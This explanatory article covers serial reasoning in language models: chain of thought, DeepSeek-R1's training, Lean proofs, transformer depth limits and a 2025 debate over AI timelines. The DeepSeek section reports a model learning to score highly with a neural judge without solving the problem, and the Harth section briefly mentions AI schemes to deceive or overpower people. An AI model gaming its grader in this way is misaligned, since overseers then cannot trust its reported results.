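# Long serial reasoning in language models, hard proofs, and AI timelines

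## How language models reason step by step, and what counts as a proof

In serial reasoning, each step needs the result of an earlier one, so the steps can't all be done at once. A long mathematical proof is the standard example. Serial reasoning matters in artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time, and researchers have disagreed about how many dependent steps a model can complete before it goes wrong. In early 2025, some writers argued that the models were so weak at this that human-level AI was more than ten years away, while others answered that the weakness was disappearing fast. Then in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic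 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the reaction, which ranged from alarm to doubt about whether the result matters much outside mathematics.

### Serial and parallel work

Squaring a number "modulo n" means squaring it, dividing by a fixed number n and keeping only the remainder. Repeating this on each remainder produces a sequence. With n = 253 and a start at 2, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36. The 3 appears because 16 squared is 256, which leaves 3 when divided by 253. Computing the thousandth number this way requires the 999th first, and a second computer doesn't help because it has nothing to work on until the first has finished.

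*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) uses this calculation to lock a message for a chosen length of time. Recovering the key takes a set number of squarings, and an organisation with a thousand machines finishes hardly sooner than a person with one machine of the same speed. The paper contrasts this with trying every possible key to a cipher, which a thousand machines finish a thousand times sooner.

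Adding up a long list can be split among many people, like the key search. With a million numbers, people could add them in pairs, doing half a million sums at once, then keep adding the results in pairs until they had the total after 20 rounds. This takes 999,999 additions whether one person or a crowd does them, but the serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, is only 20. A million squarings modulo n, each applied to the previous result, have a serial depth of a million.

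Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of no obvious way to spread the squarings over many machines, and they pointed out a shortcut for anyone who knows the prime factors of n. Since 253 is 11 × 23, Euler's theorem lets the solver replace the enormous exponent with its remainder after division by 10 × 22 = 220, which reduces a million squarings to a few dozen operations. (In a real puzzle the two primes are secret, and so large that finding them would take longer than doing the squarings.) Serial depth therefore depends on the method as well as the problem. In mathematics, too, new ideas often replace long calculations with short arguments.

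Most reasoning mixes parallel and serial work. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. They conjecture that answering mathematical questions is strictly serial, meaning that no amount of extra parallel hardware makes up for too few sequential steps. This claim is about the general case, and they allow that many particular problems may have a parallel solution, or an approximate one that is good enough.

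### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits the input into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers and sends the lists through the network's layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of the input. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

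A forward pass is one run of the input through the model's layers, and it produces one token. Because every model has a fixed number of layers, a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

A model can get around this by writing the steps down. To find the eighth number in the squaring sequence above, it can first write 4, then 16, then 3, and each number becomes part of the input for the next pass. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The researchers put a few worked examples, with their intermediate steps, before the question, and the model continued in the same style. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Later researchers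 found that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" could get a model to write such steps without any examples.

A little notation makes the link with serial reasoning exact. Call the question x, the answer a and the intermediate steps r₁ to r_K. A model that answers at once draws a from the probabilities p(a | x). With a chain of thought, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, the model draws the steps and the answer together, and the ordinary rules of probability split that draw into a product:

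p(r₁, …, r_K, a | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(a | x, r₁, …, r_K)

Each factor is conditioned on all the earlier steps, so the model computes serially and uses the text itself as memory. A mistake in r₂ is therefore part of the input to every later step, unless the model detects it and writes a correction.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

The research group Epoch AI noted in an early 2025 essay that models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less from being prompted to reason at greater length. Reinforcement learning changed this from late 2024. In this kind of training, the model makes an attempt, receives a numerical reward, and has its internal settings adjusted so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained in this way to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent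 one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with an ordinary language model and a set of problems whose answers could be checked quickly and reliably. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a simple program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code on a set of tests. Training gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for following the required format, with no reward for the quality of the reasoning.

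For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, each of those earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

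Over DeepSeek's training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, although the training did not reward length. The model began to write out checks of its work and try alternative approaches. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, accuracy and length both jumped. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this stage of training cost about $1 million, whereas leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on a model's initial training. That was one reason to expect rapid gains once companies spent more.

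The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference in behaviour with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then made up reasons why that fitted. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

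DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network judge the reasoning, because it had found that a model in a long training run learns to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. As a result, an attempt with a right answer gets the same reward whether its argument is sound or faulty, a distinction that is essential in mathematics.

### Answers, proofs and formal proofs

The first n odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on) always add up to n². This fact can be posed as three different tasks.

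In a final-answer task, the grader marks only a short answer. For example, the answer to "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?" is 10,000. A solver who works out 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, notices that these sums are squares, and guesses 100² gets full marks without proving that the pattern continues to the hundredth odd number.

A proof task requires a complete argument, and the grader judges every step. For example, the task might be to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every positive integer n. One solution is a proof by induction. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², so the claim also holds for k + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every n. An answer that only noted that the first few sums are squares would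 earn almost no credit.

A formal proof is a proof in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. In Lean, the most prominent such language, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. `Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so 2i + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. The remaining lines repeat the induction, but start from n = 0, where the sum has no terms. `ih` is the assumption about k, and `ring` does the algebra.

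According to Lean's reference manual, its kernel, a small program, checks that the proof derives the formal statement from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems it relies on. The kernel cannot check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, a gap known in MIT course notes as specification risk.

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), recalls that the big early projects in Lean needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. He mentions a standard measure of this burden, the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. By September 2026, he writes, nobody had to write Lean by hand any more, because AI could generate it. The announcement of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean,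 with no ordinary paper.

Formal proofs are attractive for training because a computer can check them quickly, as it can a final numerical answer, whereas a proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader or a model standing in for one. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that quick checking made theorem proving unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, and that most economically valuable work was not suited to it. Its example of such work was video editing, where someone has to look at each cut and judge whether it is good.

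### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. It is most useful as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060 (made-up figures), because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

A forecast needs to specify the level of AI capability it refers to as well as a date. One common target is the automation of all AI research, at which point AI systems could develop their successors without human researchers. Another is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which would also have to be able to learn an unfamiliar job or run a project whose goals keep changing. Either could arrive years before the other, though automated research might bring the broader target closer by speeding up the remaining work.

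The same Epoch AI essay shows that one forecaster's timeline can look very short or longer depending on which capability is being forecast, even when the evidence is the same. It gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would beat top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems, meaning that, given any mathematical statement and 30 days, it would find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual mathematician could. Yet the essay did not expect AI to automate all of AI research within the next few years, because much of that research depends on feedback from experiments. It also expected major difficulties in building AI workers that could fully replace people in office jobs.

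Success with proofs could therefore be strong evidence about one target and weak evidence about another. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. One question is whether language models can sustain long chains of dependent steps. A harder question is what that ability, if they have it, implies about when more capable AI will arrive.

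## The 2025 argument that serial reasoning would keep AI timelines long

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, the independent researcher Rafael Harth (2025) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably more than ten years away because language models had only just begun to reason serially. He counted AI as AGI only if it could outdo what a smart person could work out in ten years. He posted the essay in February on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. DeepSeek had recently released R1, and OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1.

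He argued that language models generate thoughts but have no separate faculty for assessing them. Hard research needs many dependent steps, as does any dangerous plan that an AI might carry out by itself, and he held that the models of early 2025 could manage only about four. He saw nothing in their design to suggest a sudden jump, so he thought that reaching the required number of steps would probably take more than a decade.

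Commenters disputed each of these premises. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the most detailed objections. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI, mostly agreed with Harth.

### Generating thoughts and assessing them

Harth thinks the human brain has two components for intellectual work. A thought generator unconsciously supplies the ideas that pop into a person's head. A thought assessor consciously evaluates ideas, as when someone mulls one over and gradually realises it is worse than it first seemed. He thinks language models have only the generator. He took the idea partly from the writer Sarah Constantin, who had compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a person who isn't concentrating.

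Harth used this to attack an older view he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of AI. They held that the brains of the dullest and cleverest people differ so little that AI should pass from below the human range to above it very quickly. Harth thinks this was roughly right about generating thoughts, where models went from worse than people to better in a few years. But he thinks it was wrong about intelligence as a whole, because improving one component while the other stays weak brings smaller and smaller gains. He argued that most benchmarks hide the problem because people and models can answer a surprising number of test questions in one go.

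The claim that the brain has specialised machinery for assessing thoughts is the least supported part of the argument. One commenter doubted that it has much. Another argued that since transformers can already handle games, images and language, they can probably learn to assess thoughts too. A third considered assessment a different use of the same system, and pointed to software that has an older model repeatedly criticise its own ideas, with good results. Harth agreed that he wouldn't expect assessment to be so difficult if he didn't believe in the specialised machinery. He offered little evidence for it beyond the resemblance between language models and inattentive people, and he told one critic that rejecting his conclusion on this ground was "completely fair".

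He gave a reason to distrust the feeling that assessment is the easy part. People tend to be impressed by mental abilities they can't observe themselves using. So they expected AI to be good at logic and bad at humour and intuition, but language models turned out closer to the reverse.

In this argument, assessment matters because serial reasoning depends on it. Harth thinks relatively few tasks need serial reasoning, but that they include hard research and any scheme by an AI to deceive or overpower people. One reader objected that a model could help someone engineer a deadly virus without doing much serial reasoning. Harth answered that human misuse is a separate danger and that his premise was about AI acting on its own.

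### The seven-card puzzle

Harth accepted that a generator alone can in principle do any serial reasoning (he calls it "sequential reasoning") by writing a chain of thought. But he thought that one wrong step ruins the whole chain. He tested successive models on a puzzle that was unlikely to be in their training data.

Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four consecutive cards each have two neighbours showing the same number. The other three each have neighbours showing different numbers. What could the seven numbers be?

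Call the cards 1 to 7, going round the circle, and let cards 2, 3, 4 and 5 be the ones with matching neighbours. Each of them gives an equation:

- card 2 has matching neighbours, so card 1 = card 3
- card 3 has matching neighbours, so card 2 = card 4
- card 4 has matching neighbours, so card 3 = card 5
- card 5 has matching neighbours, so card 4 = card 6

Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore share a number x, cards 2, 4 and 6 share a number y, and card 7 has some number z. Each of the remaining three cards must have two neighbours that differ from each other. Card 6 sits between x and z, card 7 between y and x, and card 1 between z and y, so x, y and z are all different. One solution is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2, and every other solution follows the same pattern.

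Two tempting but wrong answers are six zeros with one other number, and strict alternation (0-1-0-1-0-1-0). Both give five cards with matching neighbours, which is one too many.

In April 2023, GPT-4 answered the puzzle immediately and got it wrong. After OpenAI updated the model that June, it wrote out its reasoning. It still got the answer wrong in the attempt Harth showed, but it sometimes succeeded on other tries, which the earlier version never did. By early 2025, DeepSeek's model without R1 was checking its conclusions and starting again when they failed. It reached the key idea several times in a very long response but still submitted a wrong solution, while R1 solved the puzzle.

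This is thin evidence, since Harth used one puzzle and showed only one or two responses from each model. The puzzle also has little serial depth. He noted that a solver can apply the four equations in any order, and that only the last part of the argument needs earlier results. He called it about as easy as a puzzle can be while still needing serial reasoning. It can show roughly when models began to reason serially, but it gives almost no evidence of how quickly they would get from short chains to long ones.

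### From four steps to fifteen years

Harth then placed models and people on a scale of consecutive reasoning steps. He put DeepSeek and o3 at four and humans at infinity, because a person with unlimited time could keep making progress on a problem. He admitted that he had made the numbers up, and that getting from zero steps to one might be more than half of the difficulty. He argued that many steps separate what a smart person can figure out in ten minutes from what they can figure out in ten years. Even without unforeseen obstacles, he expected AGI to take more than ten years: "Maybe 15 years, I don't know."

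One reader questioned the placement of humans, doubting that a person with a go board and infinite time could beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Harth agreed but thought it didn't matter, because nothing people did between first walking upright and building a spaceship had required that much pure calculation, and because a person with infinite time could write a better go program.

Greenblatt objected in a comment on Harth's post, asking for concrete examples of tasks that AI would remain bad at. He guessed that Harth meant hard mathematics problems, particularly proofs, and found this confusing because models had improved so much at them over the previous year. He thought models were not much worse than the best 13- and 14-year-olds at shorter competition problems with numerical answers. He considered them weaker at proofs, though "showing some signs of life", and already pretty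 good at logic puzzles.

Harth replied that he had taken this progress into account and that extrapolating it gave about 15 years. He objected to comparing models with pupils of different ages, because those comparisons all involved short stretches of human work. He wanted a scale based on what a smart person can do in five minutes, an hour, a day, and so on.

Greenblatt answered with a calculation on that very scale. It uses the time horizon, which is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. He put the time horizon at about 30 minutes for mathematics and an hour for software engineering. His target was 64 hours, the level at which he thought things might be "pretty close to getting crazy". With a doubling time of six months, the sum for mathematics is:

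64 hours ÷ 0.5 hours = 128 = 2⁷

7 doublings × 6 months = 42 months = 3.5 years

That would be August 2028. He assumed a doubling time of six months to be cautious. The four months he considered a reasonable reading of the trend would shorten the wait to 28 months, or 2.3 years. The starting point makes less difference. Another commenter, who couldn't get an hour's worth of programming out of the models, suggested starting at 15 minutes instead of 60 for software, but that adds only two doublings, or one year at the six-month rate.

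The answer depends heavily on a steady doubling time, and Harth didn't think there was one. He had watched DeepSeek's model recheck results that were already right, and took this as a sign that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument. He expected models to gain perhaps one reliable step every so many months. He didn't say how many, but a made-up figure shows how much the two views differ. At one extra step a month, a model that starts at four steps reaches 184 after 15 years. If its number of steps doubles every six months instead, it passes 1,000 in four years. Harth allowed that the time horizon would grow faster than the number of steps, because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps, but he didn't expect it to grow exponentially.

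A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that R1 kept rechecking because DeepSeek's training gave it no incentive to keep its reasoning short. A student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour might similarly spend the other two going over the answers. If this explanation is right, the long responses are poor evidence that difficulty grows exponentially.

Harth acknowledged that serial reasoning might be a single trick and that models might go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two more years. One reader thought this was the natural thing to expect because they saw no big difference between three steps and a thousand. They argued that developers could compare many attempts at a problem and train models on the ways of breaking it up that most reliably lead to accurate answers.

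Other commenters thought money would solve the problem. If companies knew that assessing thoughts was the main barrier to AGI, they would assign their best people to it, and one commenter expected AI investment over the next couple of years to match or exceed everything ever spent on the field. Harth asked how anyone could estimate the time needed. The field began in 1956 and took 61 years to produce the transformer, so a naive forecast for an equally important idea would be another 61 years. He didn't believe that figure, but he also didn't think the forecast should count only from 2019, when the first impressive language models appeared. A commenter replied that researchers had developed the transformer about as soon as computers were powerful enough to make it useful.

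The two men's forecasts were closer than this exchange suggests. Greenblatt's extrapolation implied 2.3 years, but he expected slower progress, and his median for AGI "in a strong sense" was about seven years. Harth's rough estimate was 15 years.

### Reasoning that is hard to check

Harth also thought that mathematics was the wrong place to look for the remaining difficulty. He divided serial reasoning into three types:

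| Type | What it covers | Harth's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serial reasoning of any kind | Working out which cards in the puzzle must match; seeing that a chess move allows checkmate |
| B | Serial reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify | Retreating a bishop, without a chess engine's help, so that it can later prevent a checkmate; deciding to work on problems that everyone else is neglecting |
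| C | Forming a new concept or category to think about a problem | Grouping many different molecules as "dietary fibre" to discuss nutrition better |

He defines type B as part of A, and thinks C is best treated as part of B. He wrote that models could do a little A, and arguably were significantly worse at B and worse still at C. Some cases were hard to classify. For example, models used a helpful category when they labelled each of the seven cards by whether its neighbours matched, but they had seen the same technique countless times in training.

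Mathematics problems and nearly all benchmarks fall in the easiest category. Harth could therefore accept that models were improving quickly at proofs and still expect a long wait. He gave that progress some weight, and put himself near the middle, between people who would forecast AI from type A alone and people who think progress on A reveals almost nothing about C.

Type C matters so much to Harth because people are "remarkably bad" at long chains of explicit steps and compensate by forming concepts that summarize earlier reasoning. His example is a two-sentence proof by GPT-4o of a theorem about abelian groups, which are collections of objects that combine in any order, as numbers do under addition. The proof is short because it uses advanced ideas such as Pontryagin duality, and Harth estimates that earlier mathematicians had already done 99% of the work.

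Byrnes developed the same thought in the comments on Harth's post. People learn addition, then multiplication, then the distributive law, then modular arithmetic, and each idea builds on the earlier ones. Humans developed these concepts over a long time and handed them to language models "on a silver platter". He doubted that the models, including o3, could have developed them from scratch, and didn't expect any AI to do so without a change of paradigm. Greenblatt's arithmetic doesn't address this objection, because a 64-hour task may require many steps but no new concepts.

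A related dispute was about whether a model can learn while it reasons. Its weights, or internal settings, stay fixed during reasoning, and only the temporary values it computes from the text change. Harth suspected that this was not enough to form new concepts and make lasting use of them, but he called it a detail. One commenter thought it might be the main thing missing, because reasoning models already seemed to reason serially "just fine" once they had the necessary concepts, and because assessing thoughts does little for a system that can barely change them. Another asked why developers couldn't train a model on its partial reasoning while it was still working. The reply was that they could, but that it would be expensive and that companies profit by serving the same fixed model to many customers. The questioner answered that small add-ons, which change only 1.5% to 7% of a model's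 parameters, already made this kind of training cheap.

More speculatively, Harth thought that some people are unusually good at problems with no clearly relevant training data, such as choosing a career or a research direction. He thought that language models are bad at these problems and mostly repeat popular opinion without telling good ideas from bad. He warned that this part of his argument was unfalsifiable, and suspiciously convenient for someone who was afraid of AI and wanted timelines to be long. In a later comment, he confirmed that he badly wanted language models to be "a smaller deal" than they are, and worried that this clouded his judgement.

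### What each side said would change its mind

A commenter asked Greenblatt what lack of progress over the next three to five years would substantially lengthen his timeline. He answered that, if short timelines were right, he expected AI within that period to succeed at 70% of software tasks that take good engineers about eight hours when they have little prior knowledge of the task. By "good" he meant roughly the top 40% at Jane Street, a trading firm known for hiring strong programmers. If AI was instead stuck at tasks of around two hours, and the trend put 64-hour tasks N years away, he would move his median for AGI to about 3N years. He also gave a 35% chance that AI would automate all AI research and development within five years.

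In comments collected in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, Harth reported running his own test of ten problems on the new models shortly before he wrote the post. DeepSeek solved two and o3-mini-high, a smaller relative of o3, solved three. The DeepSeek result shocked him, mainly because of which problem it had solved, and he significantly raised his probability that language models could scale to AGI, though not to 50%. When asked what score would take him past 50%, he found the question tricky and described types A, B and C instead of naming a number.

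Harth had also offered a bet against another user's prediction of fast progress in 2026–2028, staking 600 of his reputation points on the site against the other user's 200. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. He added that people should probably stop taking him seriously if it became obvious that the world was racing towards superhuman AI in the next few years.

In the discussion under the February post, Harth wrote that the view of serial reasoning as a single trick "might be mostly confirmed or falsified in as little as 2-3 years", or between early 2027 and early 2028. He was more frightened by the possibility of steady progress, quick but not exponential, which he thought could still end in disaster even if it took 15 years.

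Harth suggested judging the harder kinds of reasoning by whether models can tell which views on an informal topic make more sense. He said elsewhere that he would be "properly terrified" if a model correctly told him outright that the prevailing view on some question was dumb. He conceded that this was not an objective test, but suspected that none of the important milestones were objective. A model could pass Greenblatt's software test and still fail this one.

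Neither man adopted the other's view afterwards. When the organisation METR published a paper that measured AI progress by time horizons, Harth said it was "not going to age well", and he later called METR's measurements flawed. He thought comparing human thinking time with machine performance worked reasonably well for chess but not for other tasks.

Greenblatt became somewhat less confident in very short timelines during 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He still disagreed with the title of Harth's post. In another Redwood Research post, he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true, but thought that AI at least that capable was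 more likely than not within ten years.

Greenblatt then raised his short-term expectations for certain software tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but more like hours or days at 90% reliability. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, so it leaves out most of what Harth put in types B and C.

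## How many dependent steps a model can take, with and without writing them down

Harth made up his figure of four consecutive steps, but computer scientists have proved theorems about how much serial work a transformer can do in one forward pass and how much more it can do with a chain of thought.

### Following five objects through a list of moves

Each layer of a transformer processes all the input tokens at once. A model with 96 layers therefore does 96 rounds of work one after another, whether it reads ten words or ten thousand.

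This causes trouble when the model has to keep track of something that changes. Suppose that five objects stand in a row, ABCDE, and a list of moves rearranges them. Each move is a string of five digits that shows which position each place takes its object from. The move 23154, for example, puts the object from position 2 first, then the one from position 3, and so on. A model that writes down the row after each move produces this:

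| Move | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| 23154 | BCAED |
| 21345 | CBAED |
| 13452 | CAEDB |
| 54321 | BDEAC |

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next move. Every step is equally easy, and the model can go on for as long as it has room to write.

To answer in one pass, the model has to work out the final row inside its layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain why this is hard in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. A layer can only use results from the layers below it, so the row after the second move has to appear in a higher layer than the row after the first. Each further move pushes the result higher, until it reaches the top layer and no layer is left to work out the next row.

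The model can do better by merging moves. The first two moves above have the same effect as the single move 32154, and the last two have the same effect as 25431. Merging those gives 24513, which turns ABCDE into BDEAC. The model can merge all the neighboring pairs at once, halving the list each round, so a million moves take only 20 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

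Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids even this. The order doesn't matter when numbers are added modulo 7, so attention can combine them all at once. Mathematicians also know fixed-depth methods for tracking rearrangements of up to four objects. They know of none for five, and most believe none exists, so five objects make a good test.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Researchers prove limits of this kind by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that work on zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is the number of its gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

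Each circuit takes inputs of one length, n, so handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each n. AC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with a depth that does not grow with n. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so let a circuit count. A TC0 family can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s, which no AC0 family can do.

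*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves limits for transformers that write little or nothing, and a guarantee for those that write more. All the results are for a fixed number of layers, and they depend on precision (the number of bits in each number the model computes with) and embedding size (how many numbers represent each token).

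| Written steps | Precision | Embedding size | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Fixed | Up to a power of n | Only problems in AC0 |
| None, or about log n | About log n bits, with no exponent | Up to a power of n | Only problems in TC0 |
| T, up to a power of n | Fixed | About log n | Every problem that circuits with T gates can solve |

Writing only about log n steps doesn't help, because a circuit could try every possible chain at once. Ten one-bit steps, for example, allow only 1,024 chains. The circuit can have a separate part for each chain and keep the answer from the consistent one.

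In the proof of the guarantee, the model computes one gate per token. The code that marks each position also stores which gate comes next and where to find its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as its next token. Later passes read that token at the first layer, so the depth of the calculation so far doesn't matter. The embedding size has to grow like log n because n positions need n different codes. The theorem also allows a different transformer for each input length.

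For the five objects, the fixed-precision limit is certain, because mathematicians have proved that the problem lies outside AC0. At higher precision, the limit rests on a conjecture, because nobody has proved that the problem lies outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n).

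Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number and round after every addition, and Li and colleagues included this rounding in their definitions. They left open whether the TC0 limit still holds under this rounding for floating-point numbers, which also have an exponent.

The guarantee applies only to carrying out a known procedure, because its proof gives the model the circuit's wiring in advance. Someone looking for a new proof doesn't know which step comes next, and finding that step may take far more work than checking it.

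### Experiments with small models

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on tasks of this kind. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write the intermediate results first. A third group had the intermediate results as extra training targets but couldn't write them down and read them back. The researchers used this group to test whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more to learn from.

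On the five-object task, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five objects, while models that wrote out each row solved it. The researchers also tested repeated squaring and the circuit value problem, in which the model has to find the output of a random circuit's last gate. If circuits of fixed depth could solve the circuit value problem, they could solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. On both tasks, a chain of thought greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers, and models without one scored lower even with the extra targets. With a chain of thought, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring.

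The squaring test is weaker evidence than it looks because Li and colleagues used prime moduli below 1,000. When the modulus is prime, anyone can use Euler's theorem to skip the long chain of squarings, as the creator of a time-lock puzzle does. A model could in principle do the same, and the models without a chain of thought may have failed because training didn't find this shortcut.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dependent steps a model can take in one pass. The researchers trained small models to track the combined result of a series of moves without writing it down. Each move rearranged five objects in one of 60 ways, out of 120 possible. Models with 2 layers stayed correct for about 8 moves, those with 4 layers for about 30, and those with 8 layers for about 110. The number of moves grew faster than the number of layers, which suggests that the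 models learned to merge moves. Models that wrote down every result were right at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing.

In a similar test on full-sized reasoning models, they replaced the chain of thought with filler and forced an immediate answer. The score of Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable Chinese model, fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, four models' scores fell by 52 to 60 points. The models still answered 13% to 33% of those problems correctly, and the largest did best, so a bigger model can do more in one pass.

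### What training finds

The limits in these theorems hold however developers train a model, but the guarantees show only that some setting of the weights would work, and training may never reach it. He and colleagues found an example in another set of rearrangements, for which a fixed-depth method exists. Without a chain of thought, their models got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128 moves.

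Another of their results also looks like a failure of training. Models that learned to write down only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing, even though models of the same depth could follow about 30 moves in one pass. Liu and colleagues report that they tried and failed to extend their theory from finished models to training.

The limits also describe what happens as n grows without end. They don't give the length at which a particular model fails, and a model with 100 layers may easily handle a list of 50 moves. So they don't support Harth's four steps, or any other fixed number, as the maximum for a model that writes down its reasoning. And they don't show that a model able in principle to take 1,000 steps will take them correctly.

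### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues built their Serial Scaling Hypothesis on this theory. The hypothesis covers mathematical questions, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems. They call a problem inherently serial only if its depth has to grow faster than any power of log n. The five-object task doesn't qualify, because merging handles a million moves in 20 rounds. The circuit value problem does qualify if some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be solved quickly in parallel. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

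Liu and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who tested models on four mathematics benchmarks. Writing longer chains of thought gave better results than spending the same number of tokens on several shorter attempts and taking a majority vote. Liu and colleagues accept that for the hardest problems the total amount of computing may matter more than its order. Finding a long proof could well be one of those problems.

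Liu and colleagues proved a new theorem about diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. If a single round stays within TC0, then even a model with unlimited rounds can reliably solve only problems in TC0, although the rounds run one after another. This is because a well-trained diffusion model gets close to its final output after a fixed number of rounds, and later rounds only make small changes. Each round has a fixed depth, so a fixed number of them has a fixed total depth.

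The theorem assumes that training has made the model good at removing noise and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the size of the problem. So it may not apply to a diffusion model that writes more intermediate text for longer problems.

### The cost of keeping track in text

Written steps get around the depth limit, but Mozer and colleagues consider them an inefficient substitute for a memory that the network updates internally. Each step uses tokens, computing time and space in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. They think writing out steps is reasonable for a calculus problem, but call it a "cop out" for the many small inferences that people make without noticing.

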